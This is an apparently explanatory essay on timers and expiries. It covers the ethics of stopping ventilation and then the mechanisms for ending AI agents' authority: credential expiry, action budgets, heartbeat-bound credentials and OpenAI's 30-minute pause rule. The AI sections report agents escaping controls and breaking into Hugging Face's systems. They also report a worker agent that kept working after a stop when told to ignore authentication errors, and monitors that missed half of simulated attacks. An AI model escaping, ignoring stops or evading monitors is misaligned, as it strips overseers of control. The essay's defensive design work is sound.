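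Answers vary widely between countries, partly because researchers have asked different questions. In *Withholding and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments in intensive care units in Lebanon*, 75 per cent of intensive care doctors found withdrawing treatment harder to practise than withholding it, mainly because withdrawing felt more active. In *Attitudes, beliefs, and practices toward end-of-life care among physicians in sub-Saharan Africa*, 21 per cent of doctors agreed that there was no ethical difference between the two, although 47 per cent thought ethicists were moving towards that view.

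At the other extreme, 89 per cent of doctors in a Swedish survey about critically ill children saw no ethical difference between withholding and withdrawing life-sustaining treatment (Ahlerup, Malmgren and colleagues, 2026, *Swedish Intensive Care Physicians' Attitudes Towards Withholding or Withdrawing Life‐Sustaining Treatment*). The survey went to 360 doctors, but only 55 returned complete answers, so it may not represent Swedish doctors well.

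The gap between withholding and withdrawing treatment is smaller in practice than some of these opinions would suggest. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study of 5,021 intensive care patients aged 80 or over in 21 European countries. Doctors withheld life-sustaining treatment from 15.0 per cent of them and withdrew it from 12.2 per cent. These figures don't directly measure doctors' reluctance to withdraw treatment, because the two groups may have differed in how ill they were or what they wanted.

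Gilbar and Karako-Eyal found that the Israeli doctors they interviewed generally took a liberal, Western view of these decisions, which helps explain why some departed from the legal limits on withdrawing ventilation. The interviews were qualitative, so they show how these doctors reason but not how common that reasoning is. If many Israeli doctors think this way, the timer is needed more to comply with the law than to satisfy doctors' consciences.

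Members of the public in Israel seem to take the distinction more seriously. *Beyond cultural stereotyping* reports on 12 focus groups with 82 people in California, Germany and Israel between 2010 and 2012. The distinction mattered strongly to religious Israelis and to some extent to secular ones. One religious Israeli said that disconnecting someone from life support was the same as killing. Being Jewish did not determine people's views, though. The participants in California all identified as Jewish and unanimously rejected any moral difference, while religious Christians in Germany thought there was one. The groups were small, and the Israeli ones included no ultra-Orthodox participants, who might have felt most strongly.

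### A bias against withdrawing

Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that much of the preference for withholding is a bias, which they call *withdrawal aversion*. They compare it to preferring things as they are and to minding a loss more than a missed gain of the same size. They argue for this explanation in their article but don't test it by experiment. Doctors who feel a difference could reply that their intuition has detected something real, and surveys alone can't settle which side is right.

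An experiment with members of the public shows that how a decision is described can change whether people accept it. Strand, Sandman and colleagues (2024), in *Withdrawing versus Withholding Treatments in Medical Reimbursement Decisions*, analysed answers from 1,067 people who had read about a medicine that was not worth its cost to the health service. Some read about a policy of withdrawing it from patients already benefiting, and others about withholding it from patients seeking it. Withholding was acceptable to 29 per cent and withdrawing to 18 per cent.

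When participants rated acceptability on a seven-point scale instead of answering yes or no, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The experiment was also about saving money on a medicine, which is very different from a dying patient's request to stop ventilation. And people do not always prefer withholding. *Nuanced Public Support for Rationing Treatments by Withdrawing and Withholding* reports that, of 11 circumstances, people considered withholding more problematic in four and withdrawing more problematic in two. Withholding may sometimes seem worse because doctors can find out whether a treatment works only if they start it.

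To counter withdrawal aversion, Wilkinson and colleagues propose an "equivalence test". A doctor who hesitates to stop a patient's treatment imagines a new patient with the same illness, prognosis and wishes. If the doctor would be willing to withhold the treatment from the new patient, then to be consistent they should also be willing to withdraw it from the current one.

Another proposal by Wilkinson and colleagues closely resembles a renewable timer. Doctors would provide a treatment for a defined period, after which it would end unless someone decided to continue. This needs no special device, and a doctor could still disconnect the ventilator when the period ended. Wilkinson and colleagues want the time limit to correct a bias that makes withdrawing treatment feel wrong, whereas the Israeli committee wanted it to respect a prohibition on withdrawing. A time limit can therefore appeal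 to people who disagree about whether withdrawing treatment is wrong.

### Whether a timer makes the decision easier

No study appears to have tested whether a timer makes it easier for doctors, patients or families to end ventilation. Ravitsky wrote only that timers "may" help carers overcome a possible emotional difficulty, and Wilkinson and colleagues report no trial of their defined treatment period. Hadassah designed its registered trial to check that the device worked safely, so it would not have answered this question even if completed.

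The nearest evidence is a survey in *Why Do Physicians Prefer to Withdraw Some Forms of Life Support* (Asch and Christakis, 1996). It asked 456 doctors of internal medicine at university-affiliated institutions to rank eight forms of life support by which they would prefer to withdraw. Asch and Christakis then compared the rankings with an expert panel's descriptions of each treatment, and found that the doctors preferred withdrawing treatments given at intervals to withdrawing those that have to run continuously.

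This fits the idea that dividing ventilation into cycles would make it easier to end. But the eight treatments also differed in other ways, such as cost, invasiveness and how quickly death followed, and eight is too few to separate these influences reliably. A ventilator on a timer also runs without a break until its term ends, so doctors may still think of it as continuous.

A timer might also leave clinicians with the hardest part of the work. In *Intensive care clinicians' experiences of palliative withdrawal of mechanical ventilation*, a consultant described having to make the decision and then "stare the family in the eye". Another said some colleagues avoided the process because it could be stressful and lead to conflict with the family. With a timer, someone would still have to judge the prognosis, talk to the family and arrange sedation. If the timer needed frequent renewal, they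 might have to repeat the family conversation each time.

Researchers could test the timer's effect without waiting for a working device. They could describe the same patient to two groups of doctors, telling one group that someone would disconnect the ventilator and the other that nobody would renew its timer. Both descriptions would need to give the same prognosis, patient's wishes and time of death. The researchers would then ask the doctors how willing they were to proceed and how responsible they would feel. They should also record what further information the doctors asked for before deciding, because a timer that made the decision easier might also make people less careful.

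## Testing the claim that nobody switched the system off

When a timer runs out, the people in charge can say that nobody switched the machine off. They may mean any of three things:

- Nobody acted at the moment it stopped.
- No act, at that moment or earlier, caused it to stop.
- Nobody is responsible for the stop.

People often show that nobody acted at the end and then assume that nobody caused the shutdown or is responsible for it. A man who sets a time bomb and goes home is doing nothing when it explodes, but his act caused the explosion. A gardener hired to water a greenhouse who stays in bed for a week performs no act that kills the plants, but is still responsible for their death.

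Anyone watching the machine can check whether someone switched it off at the last moment. The rest of the claim is harder to check, but philosophers have developed tests for it, mostly in debates about killing and letting die. Jonathan Bennett, Philippa Foot and Jeff McMahan each proposed a test of how a person's conduct is connected to an outcome. Intention and duty matter more to whether the person is responsible than to that connection.

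### Bennett's test: what else could the person have done?

In *Whatever the Consequences* (1966), Bennett distinguished killing a calf from letting it die by the other ways a man could have moved. If he killed it, relatively few of them would also have led to its death, whereas if he let it die, almost all of them would have. A doctor who unplugs a ventilator makes one of the few movements that stop it. But if the ventilator stops unless a doctor presses a renewal button, it will stop whether the doctor writes notes or eats lunch.

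A person can move in infinitely many ways, so Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, compared shares of the possible movements rather than counting them. He used a square in which each point stands for one exact way a person could have moved at a given time. Two kinds of movement take up equal areas if their descriptions are equally specific about speed and direction.

Suppose a vehicle is rolling towards a cliff and John kicks away a rock that would have stopped it. For every kick that dislodges the rock, there is a near miss, a similar kick that leaves it in place. These near misses cover as much of the square of John's possible movements as the successful kicks do, yet they are only a tiny fraction of the movements that would have left the rock alone. The successful kicks therefore take up very little of the square, and the vehicle falls because of something John did. If the rock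 had instead been lying beside the vehicle's path and John had failed to push it into place, nearly the whole square would have led to the fall, and the vehicle would have fallen because of something he did not do.

The test doesn't depend on whether John behaved badly, so it can classify a stop before anyone has judged it. It also excludes people who could have made no difference. In *Positive and Negative Relevance*, Bennett (1983) points out that if a gate at a railway crossing is open, someone may have opened it or failed to close it, but the Emperor of Japan could have done neither and has nothing to do with the gate being open.

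Bennett's test gives odd results in some cases, and the same can happen with shutdown devices. In one of his examples, Henry is in a room full of metallic dust. If he keeps perfectly still, the dust will settle, close a circuit and set off an explosion. Any movement will prevent this. Keeping still is the rare option, so by Bennett's test Henry would bring about the explosion. Bennett accepts this, but the philosopher Warren Quinn thought that Henry would only be allowing it. Office lights with motion sensors work the same way. By Bennett's test, a worker who wants the room dark and sits motionless until the lights go out has turned them off.

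A backup can also make the test give the wrong answer. In an example by Frances Howard-Snyder, an assassin shoots Victor while a second assassin waits to shoot if the first hesitates. Almost anything the first assassin could have done would have led to Victor's death, so by this test he only let Victor die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Bennett replied that the outcome to explain is Victor's death at that time. The same reply works for a machine whose operator presses the stop button at noon when a timer would have stopped it at one o'clock. The outcome to test is that the machine stopped at noon, and the operator made that happen. The reply fails if the backup would have acted at the same instant.

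### Foot's test: starting a sequence or letting it run

Foot developed her test in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967) and later essays, including *Killing and Letting Die*. Under this test, a person does harm by starting the sequence of events that leads to it, or by keeping that sequence going when it would have stopped. A person allows harm by not stepping in when they could, or by removing an obstacle that was "holding back a train of events", a phrase of Foot's that Woollard quotes in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (2008).

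A ventilator holds back the effects of an illness, so by Foot's test a doctor who unplugs it allows the patient to die. Unplugging is still an act, however, and Bennett's test counts it as doing rather than allowing.

The answer also depends on which outcome is in question. The illness was already leading to the patient's death before anyone touched the ventilator, but nothing was going to stop the ventilator until somebody set a timer. The same person can therefore start the sequence that stops the machine and only allow the death that follows. If an AI agent would otherwise have run indefinitely, whoever puts it on a timer starts the sequence that stops it.

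Foot's treatment of obstacles is the weakest part of the test. Jonathan Schaffer points out that in many guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet by removing a barrier, yet someone who shoots a person plainly kills them.

### McMahan's test: who supplied the aid?

McMahan tried to explain why removing an obstacle is sometimes killing and sometimes letting die, first in the 1993 article *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* and then in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). In an example he adapted from Judith Jarvis Thomson, a woman's body is keeping alive a violinist whose kidneys have failed. McMahan argues that if she disconnects herself, she lets him die, because she is withdrawing her own aid. If the violinist's enemy disconnects him, the physical change is the same, but McMahan counts it as killing because the enemy is ending someone else's aid.

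The aid must still be in progress when the provider withdraws it. McMahan imagines a worker who seals a cracked factory pipe, keeping poison out of the water supply. Years later the worker removes the seal and somebody dies. Although the worker supplied the seal, removing it is killing because it had become self-sustaining, meaning it needed nothing more from the worker.

McMahan counts aid as continuing if it depends on resources that belong to the provider. A ventilator meets this condition because it keeps using the hospital's equipment and electricity, even though it may look just as self-sustaining once it is running. He also allows people to succeed each other in a role, so a doctor who takes over a patient on the next shift can count as the provider of a ventilator that a colleague started.

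People who created the danger can't defend withdrawing aid on the grounds that they supplied it. McMahan holds that if someone creates a threat, protects the victim from it for a while and then withdraws the protection, creating the threat becomes an act of killing.

Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, object that the test relies on a moral judgement, because saying that resources "properly belong" to somebody means that they may rightfully use them. They prefer to ask whether the outcome would have occurred if the person had made no decision at all. If so, the person let it happen; otherwise, they caused it.

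They apply this to Tony Bland, a patient in a persistent vegetative state. In 1993 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, authorised the removal of his feeding tube and regarded this as letting him die. Persson and Savulescu reply that removing the tube caused his death, whereas not replacing an empty food bag would have let him die.

Unplugging a ventilator differs in the same way from not renewing its timer. However, a machine that stops by default stops if its renewer makes no decision. So by Persson and Savulescu's test, anyone who fails to renew the timer merely lets the machine stop, and the engineers who built the machine settled this in advance. The test is more informative if it is also applied to the decision to install the timer.

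### Intention and the duty to renew

A person's intention doesn't settle whether they did something or allowed it. A driver can kill a pedestrian without meaning to, and someone can deliberately let a child drown in order to inherit the child's fortune.

Quinn nevertheless gave intention a role in cases where an object causes the harm. In his example, a passenger wants to save some drowning people, and the train is heading towards them. Somebody is tied to the track ahead, and the passenger could stop the train but lets it go on. Quinn thought that the passenger kills the person on the track, because the train is serving the passenger's purpose. He thought it would not be killing if the passenger had failed to stop the train for some other reason and would not have minded somebody else stopping it. A timer can also serve a person's purpose, so one test for someone who lets a timer run out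 is whether they would have minded somebody else renewing it.

A duty can make an omission as serious as an act. McMahan holds that parents who don't feed their baby let it die, but that their relationship to the child makes this at least as wrong as a typical killing. Bennett keeps duties out of his test so that they don't influence the classification. He observes that when a houseplant dies of drought, whether people say someone killed it depends largely on whose job it was to water it.

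Criminal law generally punishes an omission only if the person had a duty to act, although some countries also punish failing to help a stranger in danger. The duty can come from a job. In *R v Pittwood* (1902), an English court convicted a railway gatekeeper of manslaughter because he went to lunch and left a crossing gate open, and a train hit a cart and killed a man. The duty can also come from having created the danger. In *R v Miller* (1983), the Law Lords upheld the arson conviction of a man who fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find the mattress smouldering, and moved to another room without doing anything about it.

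A nurse whose job is to renew a ventilator's timer is like the gatekeeper. Someone who puts a machine on a timer, sees that nobody is renewing it and walks away resembles the man with the cigarette. But a duty can end. In Bland's case, the Law Lords reasoned that his doctors had no duty to continue treatment that was not in his interests, so they could lawfully stop it.

### Whether the difference has moral weight

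This sorting would matter less if killing and letting die were morally equal. James Rachels's *Killing and Starving to Death* argues that letting people die is just as bad as killing them. His best-known argument, from 1975, compares two men. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to drown. Jones seems no better than Smith. Since the only difference is that Smith kills and Jones lets die, Rachels concludes that this difference has no moral weight in itself. If most killings are worse than most cases of letting die, other factors must explain it.

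If Rachels is right, a timer can change how people describe a stop but can't by itself make a wrong stop acceptable. For example, two nurses each want a patient dead. One unplugs the ventilator. The other notices that the ventilator's timer is about to run out and stands beside the renewal button without pressing it. Few people would think better of the second nurse.

Bennett also denies that the difference has moral weight, but for another reason. Suppose we think a man had only one way to kill his victim, and then learn that he had five. The extra ways are no reason to judge him less harshly. By Bennett's test, letting die is just a more extreme case of this, in which almost anything the man could have done would have led to the death.

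But Bennett distrusts examples like Smith and Jones, because both men behave so badly that a small moral difference between them could go unnoticed. Similarly, a torturer who also makes his assistant a false promise hardly seems worse than one who doesn't.

Quinn's reply to Rachels is more powerful. He argued that the distinction concerns how much justification conduct needs, which is separate from how bad the conduct is when unjustified. The police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter a home without permission, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad. Killing may likewise need more justification than letting die, even if Smith and Jones, who have no justification, are equally bad. The difference would appear only when there is a good reason to act. Persson and Savulescu, who reject the distinction, illustrate it with the common-sense view that a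 rescuer may leave one person to die by the roadside to save two others in time, but may not run one person over to reach them.

Quinn's reply shows that the Smith and Jones cases can't prove that the distinction never matters, but it doesn't show that the distinction matters much for a timer. Bennett explains that omissions are usually easier to excuse because acting would often have taken effort, or knowledge the person lacked. A renewer normally has a button within reach and an alarm that warns of the stop, so these excuses seldom apply.

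### Six ways for a ventilator to stop

In each case below, the same patient depends on the hospital's ventilator and dies soon after it stops. The doctor is in charge of the patient's treatment. Timers with a renewal button sound an alarm two hours before they run out. The table leaves out whether the patient wanted the ventilator to stop, because that affects whether stopping it was justified.

| What happens | Bennett | Foot | McMahan | Intention and duty |
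|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor pulls the plug | Doing: few movements unplug a machine | Allowing the death, by removing an obstacle | Letting die; a stranger who did it would kill | The doctor intends the stop, and may have a duty to continue treatment |
| The doctor puts a running ventilator on a timer that nobody can alter | Doing, at the moment of setting | Starting the countdown, and allowing the death | Letting die, as with the plug | As with the plug, but the doctor can't reconsider |
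| The doctor declines to renew a ventilator that always needed renewal | Allowing: almost any other conduct has the same result | Allowing, by not stepping in | Letting die | Culpable if the doctor had a duty to renew |
| The doctor moves a running ventilator to a renewable timer and later declines to renew | Doing at first, then allowing | Starting the countdown, then not stepping in | Letting die, unless the original aid was self-sustaining | Depends on what the doctor had decided at the start; creating the need for renewal can create a duty to renew |
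| A visitor silences the alarm, so a nurse who would have renewed does not | Doing | Allowing, by removing an obstacle | Killing: the visitor ends somebody else's aid | The visitor intends the stop; the nurse knows nothing of it |
| The only renewer collapses before the alarm | Neither: the renewer can't make any difference | Neither: the renewer can't step in | Neither: the renewer can't give aid | No intention; others may have had a duty to arrange a backup |

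**Pulling the plug.** The doctor switched the ventilator off. Foot and McMahan would accept this and say only that the doctor did not kill the patient. People can therefore agree about who switched off the machine and still dispute whether anyone killed the patient.

**The unalterable timer.** Here too the doctor switched the ventilator off, but with a delay. If the timer ran for one second, nobody would distinguish setting it from pulling the plug. A longer delay gives people time to prepare, but nobody has a further decision to make about the machine. In *Whatever the Consequences*, Bennett argues that a short delay, physical closeness and a simple causal chain make us more inclined to call something an action, but that none of them matters morally in itself.

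A doctor who sets a timer to stop a ventilator is like someone who sets a time bomb, in that a mechanism completes the act later. But the bomb endangers people who were safe, while the timer ends help that a sick person needs. That difference may affect whether the doctor killed the patient, but the doctor still stopped the machine.

Setting a time limit when help begins is different. Someone who lends a neighbour a pump for one day, when no other pump was available, takes nothing away when the day ends. One can tell a limited gift from a delayed withdrawal by asking what would have happened without the timer. In this case the ventilator would have kept running, so the timer was a delayed withdrawal.

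**Declining an ordinary renewal.** The tests confirm that nobody switched this ventilator off. It was always going to stop unless someone renewed it for another term, just as Bland's feeding would have stopped when a bag ran out. The doctor still made a choice that led to the patient's death and is accountable for it.

The visitor who silenced the alarm ended the ventilation without touching the ventilator, just as the violinist's enemy ended the violinist's treatment. Foot's test gives the least convincing answer, because it puts the visitor in the same class as a person who does nothing. Matthew Hanser avoids this by putting such cases in a separate category, which he calls preventing people from being saved. He thinks this is morally equivalent to allowing harm if other things are equal, but worse if the help doesn't belong to the person who blocks it. On either view, the visitor is to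 blame and the nurse is not. A record of whether the alarm reached the nurse would help investigators tell this case from one in which the nurse chose not to renew.

The renewer who collapsed did not even allow the ventilator to stop, since allowing something requires being able to prevent it. A dead-man switch on a train is meant to detect such a collapse, but on a ventilator the collapse causes a false stop. The hospital may be at fault for relying on one person, and the renewer may be at fault for not warning anyone beforehand if they knew they were likely to collapse.

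### Why the tests disagree about a converted machine

Suppose the doctor moves the patient from an ordinary ventilator to one with a daily timer on Monday, renews the timer on Tuesday and Wednesday, and lets it run out on Thursday. Israeli law is unclear on whether doctors may move a patient who is already on a ventilator to one with a timer.

Taken alone, the doctor's decision on Thursday is the same as declining to renew a machine that always needed renewal. But on Sunday, this patient's ventilator would have kept running without renewal. By Persson and Savulescu's test, the doctor's decision on Thursday let the ventilator stop, because it would have stopped anyway, but the decision on Monday caused it to stop, because it would otherwise have kept running.

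Bennett allows for conduct that affects an outcome in stages, since a person can make a difference by raising the outcome's chance from zero or by raising it to certainty. The doctor raised the chance of the stop from zero by acting on Monday, and raised it to certainty by not acting on Thursday. Bennett also says that if someone opens a crossing gate and so raises another person's chance of being hit by a train from zero to 10 per cent, they have not killed that person if a train does hit them. How much Monday's act counts therefore depends on how likely it made the stop.

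If the doctor had resolved on Monday never to renew the timer, and nobody else could renew it, the stop was practically certain from then on. The renewable timer was then in effect an unalterable one, and the doctor switched the ventilator off in two steps. If the family and other doctors could ask for renewals, and the doctor was ready to grant them, the outcome was still open after Monday, and the decision came on Thursday. The doctor's intention therefore affects how likely the stop was, as well as how much the doctor is to blame.

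By McMahan's test, it matters whether the original aid was self-sustaining. If the factory worker replaces the permanent seal on the pipe with one that somebody has to tighten every day, tightens it for two days and then stops, the poison escapes. It would be hard to say that the worker only let this happen. The worker created the danger by changing the seal and then stopped holding it off, which in McMahan's view makes changing the seal an act of killing. A hospital that puts a patient's ventilator on a timer and then lets it run out takes the same two steps, but it was already supplying the aid, so McMahan would probably still call the result letting die.

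The doctor's position on Thursday also resembles a case of what philosophers call letting oneself do harm. A woman poisons a teapot in the morning, knowing that someone will drink from it in the afternoon. If she gives no warning, she does nothing more to poison anyone, but she lets her earlier act become a killing.

Jason Hanna argues that her failure to warn falls between doing harm and merely allowing it. If she could either warn the drinker or save five strangers from drowning, it seems she would have to warn the drinker, which suggests that her failure is worse than merely allowing a death. But it seems she would not be permitted to drive over an unconscious person on a narrow road to give the warning, even if that were the only way to save five drinkers. So her failure is less serious than doing harm.

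Similarly, the doctor who put the ventilator on a timer has a stronger duty to deal with the next renewal than a passing colleague who could also press the button. A valid request from the patient to stop may end that duty. Unlike the poisoner, the doctor may have had a good reason for setting the timer, such as giving the patient a regular chance to decide.

Nobody switched the ventilator off on Thursday, but fitting the timer on Monday was still one of the causes of the stop, even if the doctor was willing to renew it. Whether the change amounted to a delayed shutdown depends on facts that other people can check, such as who had the power to renew the timer and whether anyone recorded a decision to stop before it was fitted or only afterwards.

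### What remains of the claim

| Case | Nobody acted at the end | No act caused the stop | Nobody is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling the plug | False | False | False |
| Setting an unalterable timer on a running machine | True | False | False |
| Declining to renew a machine that always needed renewal | True | True, but an omission did | False |
| Moving a running machine to a renewable timer, then declining to renew | True | False | False |
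| Silencing the alarm | True | False | False |
| The renewer collapses | True | True | True, unless someone should have arranged a backup |

Nobody acted at the end in five of the six cases, so we can learn very little from that fact alone. It is true both when the visitor silenced the alarm and when the renewer collapsed.

The claim that no act caused the stop depends on what counts as a cause. On a widely held view, one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, so failing to water a plant causes its death. A person may therefore truthfully say that no act of theirs stopped a machine, yet have caused the stop by omission. But on the same view, one could also blame every stop on whoever built the machine. It is more useful to ask whether the machine would have kept running if a particular person had acted differently, and whether that person could have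 known this.

Being responsible is also different from being at fault. A doctor who lets a ventilator's timer run out because the patient asked for this is responsible for the decision and may have decided well. Someone who insists that the timer stopped the ventilator gives up the chance to defend that decision.

It is less clear how these tests apply to people who design machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard argued in 2023 that the answer depends partly on norms and conventions that nobody has yet established. An organisation can settle some of these for its own machines by writing down, before the first term begins, who has a duty to consider each renewal and who is accountable for the result if no renewal arrives.

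## Making an AI agent's authority expire

An AI agent has several parts that can stop separately, so an expiry on any one of them leaves some of the others working. Suppose a chain of bakeries uses an agent to order flour. The agent is a program on a rented server, and it calls on an AI model that runs on specialised chips in a data centre. It holds *credentials*, digital passes that the suppliers' ordering systems check before accepting an order, and there is a limit on how many orders it may place. It can also start other agents, called sub-agents, to compare prices.

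| Where the expiry is | What stops | What can keep running | Who renews |
|---|---|---|---|
| The running process | The agent's program | Sub-agents, queued jobs, and any other program holding the same credentials | The operator, or supervising software |
| The credentials | Access to every service that checks them | The program, and whatever it can do without those services | The owner, an identity system, or a parent agent |
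| The budget | Further actions, once the allowance is used up | The program, which may sit idle with some allowance left | Whoever grants the next allowance |
| The chips | Everything that runs on them | Copies of the agent on other chips | A manufacturer, a regulator, or several governments |

The most obvious way to stop an agent is to end its process, which today is often done on command. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions, and can end the conversation and block it from continuing. The agent's credentials may remain valid after the conversation ends, so they need their own expiry.

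*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes how a service can check a credential. The owner registers a mandate, a standing grant with an expiry date. Before the service grants access, it confirms that the mandate is still in force and covers the requested action, and that a person has approved the action where the rules require it. It then issues a short-lived pass. If the flour agent's mandate lapses, the agent keeps running but can't get a new pass to order anything.

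Blocking an agent's credentials is also a convenient way to stop it on command. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator block the credentials of a single session, an agent or an entire company account. But the operator has to remember to end an agent's access on many more occasions than an employee's, which usually ends when they leave. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists a finished task, a change of model or instructions, and corrupted memory among the reasons to end an agent's access. A short-lived permission expires even if everyone overlooks these reasons.

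*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends giving fast agents a budget that limits their number of actions. The budget has to cover sub-agents as well. If the flour agent may place 100 orders and each of its 50 sub-agents gets the same allowance, the bakeries could end up with 5,000 orders.

### Stopping the sub-agents too

Stopping a parent agent does not stop the sub-agents it has already started. They may run on other computers with their own credentials, and some may have started further sub-agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* called passing a cancellation down such a chain a "largely unsolved" problem, because agents can delegate permissions without contacting any central system. There may be no complete list of the agents that the cancellation needs to reach.

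One remedy is to send cancellations faster and more widely, using a shared standard for security alerts. This still relies on a command to stop, so it fails wherever the alert doesn't arrive. The alternative is to make every sub-agent's authority depend on continuing approval from above.

A stop that applies to every agent below the parent can also halt work that should continue. Suppose the flour agent and the bakeries' accounting agent both use the same translation agent. If the flour agent has to stop, the translation agent should lose its authority to work on flour orders but keep translating invoices. *VERA* (2026) therefore proposes cancelling the particular link between two agents, and requires that an agent with another valid chain of approval stay active.

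Agents that change over time create further problems. Someone may replace an agent with a newer version, split it into two copies, or restore it from an old backup, which could bring back an expired permission. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) deals with these cases. It credits Deochake's design with already solving the simpler problem of stopping everything below a given parent, as long as the design's assumptions about clocks and keys hold.

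### How heartbeat-bound credentials work

In Deochake's design, a sub-agent's credentials work only while its parent keeps sending a signal, called the *heartbeat*. The design relies on digital signatures. The parent signs messages with its private key, and anyone can use its public key to check that a signature came from the parent. When the parent creates a sub-agent, or child, it issues a credential that ties the child to the parent's public key.

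1. **The heartbeat.** The parent divides time into numbered intervals of, for example, ten seconds. In each interval it signs a short message containing the interval's number and sends it to its children.
2. **The proof.** When a child wants to use a tool, the service that runs the tool sends it a random number. The child signs this number together with the latest heartbeat, and returns the result with its credential. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old proof.
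3. **The local check.** The service checks that the heartbeat is recent, that the parent really signed it, that the credential belongs to a child of this parent, and that the child signed the proof. For this it needs only its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so the check works even if the service has lost contact with everyone else.

The operator stops the children by stopping the parent. The parent then sends no more heartbeats, and the children lose access when the last one expires soon afterward. The parent can also cut off one child by no longer sending it heartbeats, or shut its children down in an orderly way by sending a special final heartbeat. This final heartbeat is a stop on command, but if it gets lost, the children still lose access when the previous heartbeat expires.

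The longest overrun is W + h + e, where W is the greatest age at which services accept a heartbeat, h is the length of an interval and e is the clock error. With W at 30 seconds and h at 10, it is 40 seconds plus the clock error. The extra ten seconds are there because services count whole intervals. If the parent signs a heartbeat at exactly noon and the operator stops the parent a moment later, services accept that heartbeat for the rest of its interval and for three more, until 40 seconds past noon. If the operator had stopped the parent nine seconds later, the overrun would have been only 31 seconds.

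This bound does not include the halting time, because the heartbeat controls only whether a service accepts a new request. An order the supplier accepted at 39 seconds past noon still goes ahead.

### What the tests found

With these settings, Deochake measured an overrun of 39.2 seconds. An ordinary access token, which many online services issue, can last an hour, so the paper reports a 90-fold improvement. That figure uses the token's full lifetime, the comparison least favourable to the token. Against the five-minute certificates that some systems already use, the improvement is about sevenfold. However, those certificates must be renewed through a central authority, whereas a service can check a heartbeat without contacting one.

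Deochake also tested the design on working agents that reviewed code and queried databases in a closed test environment. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model. After the coordinating agent stopped, five workers with ordinary tokens made 175 more tool calls in the roughly 45 seconds the test ran, and their tokens were still valid for almost an hour. Workers with heartbeat-bound credentials made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that.

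Those 48 calls matter if each one can change a live system. The workers made about four calls a second, so the full 40 seconds would allow about 160. Combining the heartbeat with an action budget would limit the number of actions as well as the time.

In the largest test with working agents, 49 of them formed a hierarchy with one at the top, then 3 coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. When the top agent stopped, the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds, under the calculated limit of 20. The lowest level lost access about as quickly as the highest, so the delays did not add up from one level to the next. However, services have more signatures to check in a deeper hierarchy.

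The checks barely slowed the agents down, because a check takes a few thousandths of a second while the model takes seconds to respond. Five tasks took 19.70 seconds in total with the checks and 19.56 without them, an increase of 0.71 per cent.

Another test shows why it helps to put the check outside the agent. Deochake gave a worker a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep working. When the only safeguards were rules in its own software, the worker made 20 successful calls after the stop. With heartbeat-bound credentials, it kept trying, but the services rejected all ten attempts.

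### What the heartbeat leaves to others

The guarantee depends on several conditions. The parent's and service's clocks must agree closely. When a service's clock ran 30 seconds slow, the overrun grew from 40 seconds to 70. The service must already have the parent's public key. The parent's private key must stay in protected hardware, because anyone who obtained it could keep producing valid heartbeats, and then only a message to every service could end the children's access. Every service that matters must carry out the check. A child can still do anything that doesn't need a credential, such as working on files on its own computer.

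A network fault that blocks heartbeats for 40 seconds causes a false stop for every child. Operators can have the parent sign heartbeats in advance to cover a planned disconnection. However, the children could then use those heartbeats to keep working after the parent has stopped, so each minute of protection against a false stop can add a minute to the overrun.

Most importantly, something else has to decide that the parent should stop. Deochake leaves this to people, software monitors or both, and the time they take to notice a problem adds to the 40-second overrun. If nobody ever stops the parent, the short overrun is of little use. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, half of them went undetected in all ten trials.

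The heartbeat doesn't help here, because the parent produces it automatically. Like the resets of a watchdog timer, it shows that a program is running but not that it is doing the right thing. An operator could compensate by putting a renewable timer on the agent at the top. If that agent's right to sign heartbeats lapsed every evening unless a manager renewed it, an unnoticed fault would last at most a day and 40 seconds, provided the manager didn't renew out of habit. An agent that can influence the manager raises a further problem.

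### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

People who respond to an alarm also need to know what to do when they are unsure. OpenAI adopted a rule for this in 2026, after its agents escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) explains how the rule works. Simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

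The rule makes stopping the default, and people carry it out. When the alarm goes off, responders have 30 minutes to investigate, and the activity may continue after that only if they have found the alarm to be false. If they are still unsure, they pause the activity. Without the rule, they might keep investigating while the agent kept working.

But a person still has to carry out the pause. OpenAI describes what it expects of its staff and doesn't mention a device that acts if nobody answers the page. A ventilator timer stops the machine even when everyone is asleep, but the agent's activity might continue if nobody responds. Software could instead pause the agent after 30 minutes unless a responder had recorded a reason not to. According to Axios, OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

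The rule also limits only part of the delay. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a concern, so an hour could pass between detection and the pause, on top of any time before detection. Axios reports OpenAI as saying that the current system would have paged staff more than a day before the breach in the Hugging Face incident. If so, the pause would still have come in time.

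OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools in training or evaluation. For the newer Astra, it extended the requirement to all tool use. It estimates that the monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A renewable timer uses almost no computing power by comparison, but it can't detect when the agent is doing something dangerous.

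### Chips that need an operating licence

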